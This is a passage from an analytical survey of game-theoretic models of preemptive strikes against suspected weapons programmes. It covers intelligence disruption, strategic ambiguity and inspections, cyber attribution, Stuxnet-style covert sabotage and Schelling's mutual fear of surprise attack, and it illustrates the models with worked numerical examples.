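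Even with intelligence of accuracy 0.99, she attacks after 78 per cent of all-clears, whereas without disruption the overall probability of a strike falls below 2 per cent. Whether better intelligence leads to fewer strikes therefore depends on the target. If the target badly wants the weapon, a strong suspicion of disruption removes almost all of the benefit.

### Each type builds less, yet more targets may build

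Ma and colleagues prove that a higher disruption belief either makes each type of target less likely to build or leaves its likelihood unchanged. Building can still become more common overall. In the example with an accuracy of 0.9, disrupters go from always building to building 24 per cent of the time, and ordinary targets go from 4.2 per cent to never. The overall probability of building nevertheless rises from 9.0 to 11.8 per cent, because half of all targets are now disrupters, who build more often than ordinary targets.

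When builders are harder to detect, there have to be more of them before an alarm is worth acting on, because the striker needs at least a 40 per cent chance that the alarm is real. Among 1,000 targets at the lower level of suspicion, 50 disrupters build and set off 25 alarms, about 40 ordinary targets build and set off 36, and the 910 innocent targets set off 91. About 61 of the 152 alarms are real, which just meets the threshold. At the higher level of suspicion, every builder is a disrupter and sets off an alarm only half the time, so it takes 118 builders to produce 59 real alarms against 88 false ones from innocent targets.

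In the cautious regions, the overall probability of building rises with β until β reaches L. The probability then stays at L, because each disrupter builds less often as disrupters become more common. With an accuracy of 0.9, the probability rises from 6.9 per cent when disruption is impossible to a maximum of 11.8 per cent. With an accuracy of 0.7, it rises from 22 to 48 per cent.

The effect is reversed in the aggressive regions, because the striker there is undecided after an all-clear. With an accuracy of 0.55, an ordinary builder gets an all-clear 45 per cent of the time and a disrupter 50 per cent of the time. For a given amount of building, an all-clear is therefore more likely to be wrong, so fewer builders are enough to bring the striker to the threshold. The overall probability of building falls slightly, from 44.3 to 42.3 per cent.

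Ma and colleagues argue that the striker loses because she attacks more and both types build less, so more of her attacks fall on innocent targets. This explanation fits the aggressive regions, where she does as well as if she always attacked. Since a justified strike is worth more to her than a mistaken one, her payoff there falls when fewer of the targets are builders.

The published proofs by Ma and colleagues confirm that, in the cautious regions, her payoff is still the probability that no programme exists, so the additional strikes, including mistaken ones, do not lower it on average. Her payoff falls from 0.910 to 0.882 because the probability of building rises by 2.8 percentage points. A government would be wrong to blame this loss on attacking too readily, since attacking less often would only encourage more disrupters to build.

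These results assume that the striker's belief is correct, so that a disruption belief of 50 per cent means half of such targets are disrupters. Ma and colleagues go further in their introduction and write that she benefits from being led to believe that disruption is unlikely. That does not follow if the belief is false. Suppose half of all targets are disrupters while everybody thinks only 5 per cent are. At an accuracy of 0.9, every disrupter builds, the striker ignores most alarms, and her actual payoff is about 0.56 instead of 0.882.

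The opposite error helps the striker. If only 5 per cent of targets are disrupters but she is known to believe that half are, building falls to 1.2 per cent and her payoff rises to 0.951. However, she attacks innocent targets nearly twice as often as the facts would justify. A striker may thus benefit from appearing more suspicious than she has reason to be, if her rival believes it.

### What accuracy is worth when the signal may be noise

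In all five regions, more accurate intelligence benefits the striker and both types of target, except that a disrupter's payoff stays at 1/2 while the striker follows the signal. Accuracy helps the striker even against a target who can reduce any signal to a coin toss, because innocent targets leave their signals intact. When accuracy is 0.99, an innocent target sets off a false alarm once in a hundred times, so an alarm is strong evidence of a programme even though a disrupter who builds sets it off only half the time.

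Ma and colleagues add that the striker gains less from a more precise signal when disruption is more likely. Their derivatives support this only for changes in β that keep her in the same region. In the example, raising accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.062 to her payoff when disruption is impossible and 0.104 when her disruption belief is 0.5. The second gain is larger because there was more building to prevent. Suspecting disruption can therefore be a reason to spend more on intelligence, at least against a target whom accurate intelligence can deter.

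### The commitment trap

At an accuracy of 0.9 and a disruption belief of 0.5, a disrupter gets 0.583 and the striker gets 0.882. If he could destroy his technology and prove it, he would get 0.603 and she would get 0.931. Both would be better off, so Ma and colleagues ask why he doesn't turn the technology off.

If she believes his promise, he gains by breaking it. A striker who is certain that her signal is intact attacks after only 44 per cent of alarms, so a disrupter who has secretly kept his technology can build, avoid an alarm half the time, and avoid attack after most of the alarms that do occur. His payoff is then 0.779, compared with 0.603 if he keeps his word, and hers is 0.165. She therefore has good reason not to believe the promise, so making it cannot gain her trust. This is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes, except that the promise concerns what the striker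 will be able to see.

High suspicion also removes the advantage of having the technology. Disrupters and ordinary targets both get 0.583, because the striker attacks often enough that a disrupter does no better by building than by staying innocent. The ordinary target suffers because the striker suspects him of an ability he has never had, and the striker has no reason to believe either type's denials.

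Ma and colleagues write that both players would gain from a convincing turn-off, but by their own formulas the disrupter gains mainly when suspicion is high. If the striker's disruption belief is only 0.05, the disrupter already gets 0.779. Proving that he had given up his technology would lower this to 0.603, so he would refuse even if he could prove it. The same holds at an accuracy of 0.55, where giving it up would lower his payoff from 0.357 to 0.321 if suspicion were low, but raise it from 0.278 to 0.321 if suspicion were high.

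The abstract of the 2020 working paper by Ma and colleagues was more exact than the published one about how disruption affects each side. In that version, disruption always hurts the striker, and it benefits the target only if the striker thinks the target is unlikely to have the technology. The claim in the published abstract is broader: greater disruption can lower everyone's payoff. The earlier wording makes it clearer that the technology is tempting because the target does best when nobody suspects him of having it.

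Ma and colleagues take the technology as given. They outline a version in which the players first pay for intelligence and disruption, but do not solve it. The example suggests how the trap would work at that stage. Suppose accuracy is 0.9 and any target can secretly buy the ability to disrupt for 0.1. If nobody bought it, the striker would be unsuspicious and a buyer would gain 0.176 before paying. If everybody bought it, she would be highly suspicious and the ability would be worth nothing. The share of buyers therefore settles at the boundary, 11.8 per cent, where she attacks after about 61 per cent of alarms and the ability is worth its price. Every target, buyer or not, then expects a payoff of about 0.594, compared with 0.603 if the ability had not been for sale.

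### Imperfect disruption and outright deception

Ma and colleagues assume that disruption always works, but it can fail in *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019). Every target in this model has the disruption technology, and both sides know the probability that it works. Only the striker knows how accurate the intelligence is. The target may open his facilities instead of risking an attack.

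Making disruption more likely to work still harms the target, even when it sometimes fails and the striker knows he has the technology. In one example, the accuracy of the intelligence is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1, and the payoffs are r1 = 0.1, w1 = 0.3, r2 = 0.2 and w2 = 0.4. Raising the chance that disruption works from zero to one half lowers the payoff of a target who keeps his facilities closed from 0.25 to 0.206, and raises his probability of building from 67 to 77 per cent. In another example, with w1 = 0.7, raising the chance from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers his payoff from 0.664 to 0.626 and raises his probability of building from 44 to 58 per cent. Biran and colleagues conclude that he would do best to scrap the technology if he could commit to it.

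A bigger simplification is that disruption in the model only adds noise, while real targets also deceive. The ransomware group DarkSide, which extorted millions of dollars from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, announced after American threats that it was shutting down, and experts suspected a ruse. Ma and colleagues cite the case as an example of disruption, but a false announcement is meant to produce an all-clear rather than a random signal.

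Hendricks and McAfee's *Feints* studies active misdirection in a game between an attacker and a defender. When the signal reveals little about the attacker's plans, he always puts more resources into the attack than into misleading the defender. If a builder in the present model could similarly mislead the striker, making an all-clear more likely than an alarm, a striker facing many such targets might have more reason to attack after an all-clear than after an alarm, and the proof that she never reverses her intelligence's advice would fail.

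### One round and two choices

The game ends after one signal and one decision, which favours the disrupter because noise hides a programme less well as reports accumulate. Suppose the striker could collect ten independent reports, each with an accuracy of 0.9, before deciding. An innocent target would set off one alarm on average, and a disrupter who was building would set off five. If the striker treated four or more alarms as proof of a programme, she would catch 83 per cent of such disrupters and wrongly accuse about one innocent target in 78.

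The striker may not have time to collect repeated reports, and the reports may not be independent. Ten analysts who rely on the same mistaken informant in effect provide only one report. Repetition also helps little when accuracy is 0.55, since even an undisrupted signal is then almost noise. Ma and colleagues say their framework adapts readily to repeated games, but they do not work one out. Their results are most useful for a striker who must decide quickly or whose sources all share the same weakness.

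Limiting each player to two choices also matters. A government can stop just short of a weapon, and its rival can impose sanctions or sabotage equipment instead of bombing. In all the regions but one, the striker's belief after one of the signals is exactly at her threshold, where attacking and holding back are equally good, and a third option could easily be better than either. In the example, both are worth 0.6 to her at the threshold. Sabotage worth 0.5 against a builder and 0.8 against an innocent target would be worth 0.68 there, so she would choose it, and the attack probabilities in the table would no longer apply.

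### Strikes that fail and targets that hit back

The models assume that a strike always destroys the weapon, though Jelnov and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. More of the argument depends on this assumption than is apparent. Let e be the probability that a strike succeeds, and suppose that a failed strike leaves the target with his weapon and otherwise unharmed. If he builds and she attacks, his expected payoff is then 1 − e instead of 0. The models require this to be lower than r1, his payoff when she attacks him by mistake. With r1 = 0.125, strikes must therefore succeed more than 87.5 per cent of the time.

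If strikes succeed 60 per cent of the time, a target who expects an attack whatever he does gets 0.4 by building and 0.125 by not building. The expectation of war can then become self-fulfilling, just as it could if r1 were negative. A failed strike would usually do some damage, so the success rate needed to prevent this is lower than 87.5 per cent. But deeply buried or dispersed facilities could still make this outcome possible, and the target has a strong incentive to bury and disperse them.

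Retaliation can make a strike more likely. Suppose that any strike, justified or not, provokes retaliation that lowers the striker's payoff by 0.2. This reduces w2 to 0.55 and r2 to 0.3 and raises her threshold from 0.4 to 0.56. With an accuracy of 0.9 and a disruption belief of 0.5, she still attacks after 83 per cent of alarms, because that figure depends only on the target's payoffs. The overall probability that the target builds rises from 11.8 to 20 per cent, and the probability of a strike rises from 12.3 to 15 per cent. She would stop attacking altogether only if her expected loss from retaliation exceeded the value of a successful strike.

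As with a change in the cost of mistakes, this holds only if the target notices and adjusts. In a crisis that lasts only weeks, he may not have time, and the immediate effect of retaliation would then be restraint.

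## When uncertainty restrains a strike, and when better information backfires

So far the striker has wanted to attack a target that is building weapons and spare one that is not. Some governments have the opposite preference. A government that wants to overthrow a hostile neighbour may attack if the neighbour is weak but hold back if it already has weapons to use against the invading army, so doubt about whether the neighbour has such weapons protects it.

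### A striker who would attack only the unarmed

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, study a small state that leaves a big one unsure whether it has advanced weapons. They cite Israel's silence about its nuclear arsenal, and a North Korean official who told visiting American scientists that the United States might act if it were certain the North had the bomb. A state without such weapons can use the same policy to look stronger than it is, as Saddam Hussein seems to have done.

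In their model, the target starts unarmed and secretly decides whether to invest in weapons, which he may fail to acquire. The striker then attacks or holds back. Let g be her gain from attacking an unarmed target, k her extra loss if he turns out to be armed, and d her loss from leaving an armed target alone. Her payoffs are as follows.

| | Target unarmed | Target armed |
|---|---|---|
| **Striker attacks** | g | g − k |
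| **Striker holds back** | 0 | −d |

If she thinks he is armed with probability q, she attacks when

g > q·(k − d).

The result depends on whether k or d is larger. Suppose g = 0.2, k = 1 and d = 0.6, so that fighting an armed target is worse than living with him. She then attacks only if q is below 0.5. Now suppose g = −0.2 and d = 1.5, with k still 1, so that she gains nothing from war itself but would rather fight an armed target than live with him. She then attacks only if q is above 0.4, a strike threshold like the one in the earlier models. A report that the rival probably has the weapon would therefore lead her to hold back in the first case and attack in the second.

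Much of this difference comes from timing. Jelnov and colleagues assume that an attack destroys the weapon before anybody can use it, which fits an unfinished programme. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the target can defend himself with his weapons, which fits a finished arsenal. A target may therefore want to look innocent while he is building weapons and dangerous once he might have finished.

Only the striker knows her own g. Doves have a negative g and do not want to attack even an unarmed target. Hawks have a g large enough that they would attack even an armed one. Opportunists fall in between and would attack a target they knew to be unarmed, but not one they knew to be armed. When they are unsure, those with a larger g will attack despite a higher chance that the target is armed. The target also privately knows whether he is normal or "crazy", Baliga and Sjöström's term for a target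 who might share his weapons with terrorists, which makes d larger.

Perfectly reliable inspectors could establish whether a potential target is armed, but the target may refuse them. If inspections always reveal the truth, opportunists attack every unarmed target. For the range of payoffs that Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on, the target therefore always tries to arm. If the target refuses inspection, some opportunists hold back for fear that it is armed. Being unarmed is then less dangerous, so the target has less reason to arm.

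An example shows the size of the effect. Let k = 1. One target in ten is crazy, with d = 1.5, and the others are normal, with d = 0.5. Among strikers, 40 per cent are doves and 10 per cent are hawks. The rest are opportunists, most of them weak. Of all strikers, 45 per cent have a g between 0 and 0.2, and 5 per cent have one between 0.2 and 0.4. The target loses 1 if the striker attacks when he is unarmed and 0.5 if she attacks when he is armed. Trying to arm lowers his payoff by 0.06 and works four times in five.

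With inspections, the target always tries to arm. Only hawks attack if he succeeds, and every striker except the doves attacks if he fails, so attacks occur in 20 per cent of all cases. With ambiguity, the target tries to arm 70 per cent of the time and is armed 56 per cent of the time, which is just enough to restrain the weak opportunists. The striker then attacks in 15 per cent of cases. Ambiguity lowers a normal target's expected loss from 0.22 to 0.15, ignoring the small cost of an inspection. Every type of striker is also better off, because fewer targets are armed.

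The strong opportunists make mistakes because they attack without knowing whether the target is armed. More often than not he is, and they would have held back had they known.

The fall in attacks depends on weak opportunists being so common. If opportunists of every strength were equally common, Baliga and Sjöström's formulas imply that ambiguity could reduce arming only if attacks were more frequent than under inspection. For example, if trying to arm costs 0.10, ambiguity reduces the share of targets who try from 100 to 90 per cent but raises attacks from 20 to 25 per cent of cases. The model supports the claim that ambiguity discourages arming better than it supports the claim that ambiguity prevents war.

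### Why an armed target also refuses inspection

One might expect this ambiguity to disappear, since an armed target could deter opportunists by showing them its weapons, and any target that refused would then look unarmed.

In the ambiguous equilibrium, the target doesn't display his weapons because the striker would take the display as a sign that he is crazy. A crazy target values his weapons more in peacetime than a normal one does, so he has more to gain from a display that prevents an attack. If the striker is convinced that he is crazy, she is more willing to attack than if he had no weapons at all. In the example, even a dove would attack if her g was above −0.5.

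Ambiguity can therefore be an equilibrium only if the striker is very afraid of leaving weapons with a crazy target. If fighting an armed target were worse for her, showing weapons would always make an attack less likely, and full disclosure would be the only equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium when ambiguity is, and the payoffs don't determine which one the countries will reach. That depends on what the striker would conclude from a display of weapons, which the target can hardly be sure of beforehand.

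In *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (2018), Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser add a provocateur, who has no bomb but refuses inspectors because he hopes an unjustified attack will win him support at home and abroad. A striker who suspects this motive should treat a refusal as weaker evidence of a programme, so this doubt can also hold her back.

### Tough and conciliatory messages

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the striker can try to influence the target's choice by first sending a message that doesn't bind her or directly affect her payoff. In the equilibrium where messages change the target's behavior, opportunists, who fall between doves and hawks, send a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections. The target then always tries to arm and shows his weapons if he succeeds. Doves and hawks send a conciliatory message, after which a normal target is less likely to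 arm and reveals nothing.

Hawks sound like doves because they intend to attack in any case and would rather fight an unarmed enemy. Opportunists ask for information because only they would use it. They accept a greater risk that the enemy will arm in return for knowing when an attack is safe.

The conciliatory message reassures the target only if hawks are rare compared with doves. Otherwise, the target suspects a trap and arms anyway. Baliga and Sjöström argue that hawks will be rare when the weapons are very powerful, because few leaders would attack a nuclear-armed state without strong evidence that it was about to pass its weapons to others.

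The case for inspections depends largely on how expensive weapons are. If they cost so much that the target would not arm even if everybody could see that he was unarmed, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are very cheap, he will probably arm either way, and at least some opportunists prefer to know whether he has. Ambiguity can make every type of striker better off only when the cost is between these extremes. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, similarly find that deterrence by doubt is best for both sides only under limited conditions, and that ambiguity leads to arming and conflict under others.

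The striker in this model has no spies. Very good spies would reveal what inspectors would, with or without the target's consent, so he would have the same reason to arm as under full disclosure. Better intelligence would then encourage the weapons programme it was meant to detect. The striker could avoid this only by promising not to attack an unarmed target, and an opportunist would break that promise.

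### When only the striker knows how good her information is

Even a striker who wants to attack only real programmes behaves differently if the target cannot tell what she knows. Ma and colleagues work out a case in which her belief about disruption, β, is private. The target knows only that β has a 10 per cent chance of being 0.9 and a 90 per cent chance of being 0.1. The accuracy is 0.55, and the payoffs are those from their main example.

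The more suspicious striker attacks regardless of what her intelligence shows. The less suspicious one attacks after every alarm and after 21 per cent of all-clears. Disrupters always build, and ordinary targets build 38 per cent of the time. The more suspicious striker's payoff is 0.735, compared with 0.611 for the less suspicious one. If the target knew the more suspicious striker's belief, her payoff would fall to 0.606, slightly below the other striker's.

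Secrecy helps the suspicious striker because the target does not adjust to her suspicion. If disrupters knew how suspicious she was, they would build only 47 per cent of the time. Since they do not know, they all build, and about 94 per cent of her attacks hit a real programme. However, she attacks in every case, compared with 71 per cent if her belief were known. She gains by fighting more wars, most of them justified, and only if her suspicion is correct. If only one target in ten were really a disrupter, her payoff would fall to 0.611.

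The result changes more when only the striker knows how accurate her intelligence is. In the model by Biran and colleagues, she never needs to randomize, though her choices look random to the target because he cannot see her accuracy. If he expects her intelligence to be good on average, he builds rarely, and she attacks after an alarm only if her accuracy is above a cutoff. If he expects it to be poor, he builds often, and she attacks after every alarm, and also after an all-clear if her accuracy is low enough.

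Suppose accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1, disruption is impossible, and the payoffs are again those from Ma and colleagues. The target then builds 16 per cent of the time, and the cutoff is 0.77. The table compares two strikers in this case with the same strikers when everybody knows their accuracy.

| | Known to both, α = 0.6 | Known to both, α = 0.9 | Known to striker only, α = 0.6 | Known to striker only, α = 0.9 |
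|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target builds | 31% | 6.9% | 16% | 16% |
| Strike, all cases | 43% | 6.8% | 0% | 23% |
| Striker's payoff | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Target's payoff | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

When only the striker knows how accurate her intelligence is, better intelligence leads to more strikes instead of fewer. A striker with poor intelligence ignores her alarms because the target rarely builds, and he rarely builds because he fears she may be better informed than she is. The target also does worse against a better-informed striker, which illustrates Ma and Biran's point that he need not gain from her accuracy. Biran and colleagues add that he may even benefit from overestimating her intelligence when it is poor, because his caution then persuades her not to strike.

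The striker with poor intelligence gains by hiding its quality, while the one with good intelligence would do better if the target knew how good it was. But proving it could expose her sources, and the target might then find a way to block them. The reversal also depends on the target expecting good intelligence on average. If he expects poor intelligence and builds often, greater accuracy still makes the striker less likely to attack, because she stops attacking after all-clears.

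### Better attribution and weaker deterrence

A state may also know that it has been attacked without knowing who did it. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model this problem in cyberwarfare. A defender facing several possible attackers observes an imperfect signal of whether an attack took place and who made it, and she wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. She responds to an attack instead of preempting one, but like a state considering a preemptive strike, she has to act on evidence that may be wrong.

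The defender can make three kinds of error. In a detection failure, she misses an attack. In a false alarm, she sees one that did not happen, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when hackers working for its own Michigan branch imitated a Russian intrusion. In a misidentification, she blames the wrong party. In 1998, for example, the Pentagon at first attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

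If one of several possible attackers becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects him more and the others less, so the others can attack more safely. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, hiding behind a country with a reputation for such attacks. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

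Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does detecting more attacks if the newly detected ones are no harder to trace than the rest. Deterrence is also stronger when the defender misses an attack than when she blames the wrong party for it, because every misidentification makes her trust her other evidence less.

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the attacks are hard to trace. Suppose the defender retaliates only if she is at least 70 per cent sure of the culprit. She has found 40 attacks with the same technical traces, and her main suspect made 30 of them, so she is 75 per cent sure each time and retaliates. New sensors then uncover another 40 attacks with these traces, half of them his. She is now only 62.5 per cent sure, so she does not retaliate after any of the 80. The suspect has less to fear and attacks more. The National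 Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* describes the danger as better detection making a country more reluctant to respond.

Seeking too much certainty can also weaken deterrence when a striker is watching a single target. With the payoffs from Ma and colleagues, an accuracy of 0.9 and no disruption, the target builds 6.9 per cent of the time and the striker's payoff is 0.931. Now suppose a new source provides proof with a third of the alarms set off by real programmes, and never with a false alarm. The remaining alarms are weaker evidence than before because they include all the false ones.

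She attacks whenever she has proof, but she gets proof in only 30 per cent of the cases where the target is building, which is not often enough to deter him. To keep him from always building, she must sometimes attack on an alarm without proof. She will do so only if programmes are common enough to make such alarms credible, so the target now builds 10 per cent of the time and her payoff falls to 0.923.

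The striker still has all the information she had before. She could restore the old deterrent by ignoring the proof and treating all alarms alike, but once she sees an alarm without proof, she no longer wants to act on it. The innocent target's risk of attack falls from 4.4 to 1.4 per cent. Accuracy always helped the striker in the earlier models because it improved every alarm equally, but real intelligence seldom improves so evenly.

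Baliga and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to retaliating more after some signals, but perhaps less after the most ambiguous ones. She should direct her extra threats at the adversaries who would respond to them most, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. Baliga and colleagues also find that a new weapon always benefits her if it is more destructive than any she already has, whereas a milder one can weaken deterrence. A striker who acquires a way to sabotage a programme may face the same problem if her rival comes to expect sabotage instead of bombing.

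### Corrupting a rival's view of his own progress

Sabotage has a different effect when the target does not know it is happening. Around 2008, engineers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant noticed too many centrifuges failing. One estimate puts the normal failure rate at up to 10 per cent, and Natanz's may have exceeded 20. The cause was Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which changed the centrifuges' speed while the monitoring instruments showed nothing wrong. Iranian officials suspected bad parts, incompetence or traitors, and fired some of their own scientists.

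*Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models this kind of operation as an attack on the target's knowledge of his own project. The project will succeed with probability b, which the target cannot observe. He sees only a reading of b, such as his record of test results. Covert sabotage divides this reading by 1 + γ but, in the model, does no physical damage. The other state also threatens sanctions unless he gives up the project.

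Let V be the value of success to him and S his loss from the sanctions, and let p be the probability he gives to his rival being unable or unwilling to afford such sabotage. If he sees a reading θ, Vićić and colleagues put his estimate of success at

(p + (1 − p)(1 + γ))·θ.

He gives up if this is below S/V. Suppose S/V is 0.3 and sabotage halves the reading. If he has never thought of sabotage, he abandons the project when its real chance of success is below 30 per cent if there is no sabotage, or below 60 per cent if there is. If he thinks sabotage has a 20 per cent chance, these cutoffs fall to 25 and 50 per cent. If he is practically certain of it, they fall to 15 and 30 per cent.

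Once the rival expects sabotage, the state carrying it out does no better than if sabotage were impossible, because the rival fully allows for it. But stopping would leave the state worse off, since the rival would keep correcting for sabotage that was no longer happening and become overconfident. The state is therefore stuck with an expensive operation that no longer benefits it. A state that can't carry out sabotage is worse off if its rival suspects that it can, so it has no reason to bluff.

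The formula for the target's estimate holds his suspicion of sabotage fixed, but a low reading should raise it, because sabotage produces low readings. If every value of b is equally likely beforehand, a suspicion of 20 per cent rises to 33 per cent when he sees a reading in the range that sabotage can produce. The cutoff under sabotage is then 45 per cent instead of 50, so the method still works, but less well than Vićić and colleagues calculate.

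Vićić and colleagues suggest that Stuxnet helped bring Iran to the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, by making its leaders doubt that their scientists could succeed. The evidence is mostly timing, and some of it fits their account poorly. Security researchers identified the worm in 2010, while talks with the major powers began in 2011 and showed signs of success only in 2013. By then Iran knew why its centrifuges had failed, so according to the model its confidence should have recovered. They reply that the negotiations had gained a momentum of their own, and accept that nobody can know what would have happened without Stuxnet.

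They have better evidence that exposure undermines the method. After a fire at Natanz in 2020 and a blackout there in 2021, Iranian officials quickly suspected sabotage, and the foreign minister promised more advanced centrifuges in response. In North Korea, only one of eight early missile tests succeeded, and Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation into American interference while publicly honouring his scientists. Experts still disagree about whether the United States was sabotaging those tests.

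Such an operation appeals to the striker because it may make an attack unnecessary. Vićić and colleagues recount that President George W. Bush wanted an option between air strikes and doing nothing, and that Stuxnet met this need. A secret programme usually leaves the striker uncertain, but in this case she knows more about the programme's prospects than the target does.

### Which uncertainty moves the striker in which direction

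Uncertainty about when a programme will finish can push the striker towards an early attack even when she is sure that the programme exists. Suppose that she would lose 10 if the target got the weapon and 3 if she went to war, and that if the weapon is not finished within a year, there is an even chance that the programme will have collapsed by itself. If she knows that the weapon is three years away, waiting a year and attacking only if the programme survives reduces her expected loss from 3 to 1.5. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the target will finish within the year without her noticing, her expected loss from waiting is 3.2, so she attacks now. A later expected date does not reassure her much if the date is very uncertain.

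Doubt about whether a strike would work usually restrains her, since a 50% chance of failure doubles her strike threshold. This calculation is the same whether she knows the odds exactly or has only a rough estimate with the same average. But if she expects the target to bury his facilities, she has a reason to strike this year, before a strike becomes less effective.

Retaliation matters most when the worst case is very bad. With the same losses from the weapon and the war, a 5 per cent chance of retaliation that would inflict a loss of 100 on her adds 5 to her expected loss from war, which raises her strike threshold from 30 to 80 per cent. The target may not need a finished weapon to deter her. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists three ways a state that could build nuclear weapons might deter others without having built any: threatening to build them, threatening a delayed attack,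 or leaving its enemies in doubt about what it already has.

An ally may add to the uncertainty. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models American policy towards Taiwan and finds that if nobody knows how likely American intervention is, China acts as if it will happen and Taiwan acts as if it will not. This result assumes that both plan for the worst, and a more optimistic attacker would be harder to restrain.

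| What is uncertain | When it makes a strike more attractive | When it makes a strike less attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the capability exists | The striker wants to destroy an unfinished programme, and both sides know that her intelligence is poor or open to disruption | She would attack only an unarmed target, or her intelligence is poor but the target expects it to be good and rarely builds |
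| When it will mature | The target might finish before she can act | She has time to see whether the programme fails, or hidden sabotage may persuade the target to give up |
| Whether a strike would work | She expects her chance of success to fall if she waits | Her chance of success is low and will not get much worse |
| How the target would retaliate | He is likely to become more dangerous later, or to pass his weapons on | There is even a small chance of a disastrous response, from him or from an ally |

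## Mutual fear of a first strike when warning and command systems are disrupted

So far, only one of the two states could strike. When both are armed, either can, and each has a reason to attack if it expects the other to. Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether this could lead two rational players into a war that neither wanted. The chapter based on it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) starts with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either belief gives him a reason to shoot first.

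### When striking first is best

Schelling gives the two states the payoffs below, with the row state's payoff first. The number h, between 0 and 1, is the value of a successful surprise attack.

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 1, 1 | −h, h |
| **State attacks** | h, −h | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither has a reason to attack a rival who will certainly wait. Let P be the probability that the rival attacks. A state that waits expects (1 − P) − P·h, and a state that attacks expects (1 − P)·h. Attacking is better when

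P > 1 − h.

If h is 0.5, a state attacks once it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. If h is 0.9, that threshold falls to 10 per cent.

Schelling also gives a rule for other payoffs. Let V be the value of peace to a state, F the value of striking first, W the value of a war in which both attack at once, and S the value of suffering a first strike. The state attacks when

P / (1 − P) > (V − F) / (W − S).

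The numerator of the right-hand fraction is a side's loss from attacking a rival who would have waited, and the denominator is its loss from waiting when the rival attacks. The strike threshold for secret programmes has the same form, but in that case the striker worried about what her target had built. Each side now worries about what the other will do, which depends partly on what the other fears.

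Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold probability the "critical risk" and used it to judge American weapons policy. He assumed that a state that strikes does equally well whether or not its rival was also about to strike, so W equals F and the critical risk is (V − F)/(V − S).

His example is a plan to put intermediate-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe, on the theory that more American weapons would make a Soviet attack less attractive. Suppose Soviet leaders valued peace at 100, striking first at 40 and suffering a first strike at −20. Their critical risk would be 60/120, or 50 per cent. The new missiles would hardly lower the value of a Soviet first strike, which could destroy them on the ground, but they would make an American first strike much more damaging. If the value of suffering a first strike fell from −20 to −100,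 the critical risk would drop to 30 per cent. Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect an American attack, since the missiles would make striking first more tempting for the United States.

Ellsberg preferred missile submarines, mobile missiles and bombers kept in the air. These can survive an attack and retaliate, so they make a Soviet first strike less rewarding without making an American one much more rewarding. If striking first were no better for the Soviet Union than suffering a first strike, its critical risk would be 100 per cent, and it would have no reason to strike even if it were certain of an American attack.

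### How warning systems feed the fear

Mutual fear of a first strike does not always grow. Schelling tests this by giving each side a probability, known to both, of attacking through madness or accident. With h at 0.5 and a 20 per cent probability on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. With 80 per cent on each side, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. If one side's probability is 80 per cent and the other's is 20, the side with the lower probability attacks in self-defence, and the other, knowing this, attacks too.

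Fear therefore has an all-or-nothing effect. Either the original danger is enough to make at least one side strike, or both sides can see that it isn't, and neither has to worry that the other will strike out of fear.

Fear of attack can spiral when both states rely on imperfect warning systems. An operator may miss an attack by mistaking aircraft for seagulls, or raise a false alarm by making the opposite mistake, and for a given system, reducing one error increases the other. A state that grows more afraid will usually accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival has more to fear and adjusts its own system in the same way.

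Suppose a crisis adds 4 percentage points to the danger on each side, and each side responds to every extra point by accepting half a point more risk of attacking by mistake. The responses add 2 points, then 1, then a half, and so on, for a total rise of 8 points. If each side responded point for point, the danger would keep rising until one of them attacked. Either result is possible in Schelling's equations, depending on the warning systems and the payoffs.

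Better warning also makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed. If surprise attacks by either side succeed with probability Q, the threshold rises from 1 − h to 1 − Q·h. With h at 0.9 and Q at 0.5, a state needs a 55 per cent probability of attack before it strikes, rather than 10 per cent. Schelling concludes that it can be worth paying to improve an enemy's warning system. He compares the two states to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business.

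### How private estimates make fear decisive

In Schelling's first model, both sides know exactly what peace and war are worth. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models what happens when each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of these values. Two armed groups choose between peace and attack in every period. F, W and S are defined as before, and V is the value of lasting peace. Striking first is better than a simultaneous war, which is better than suffering a first strike.

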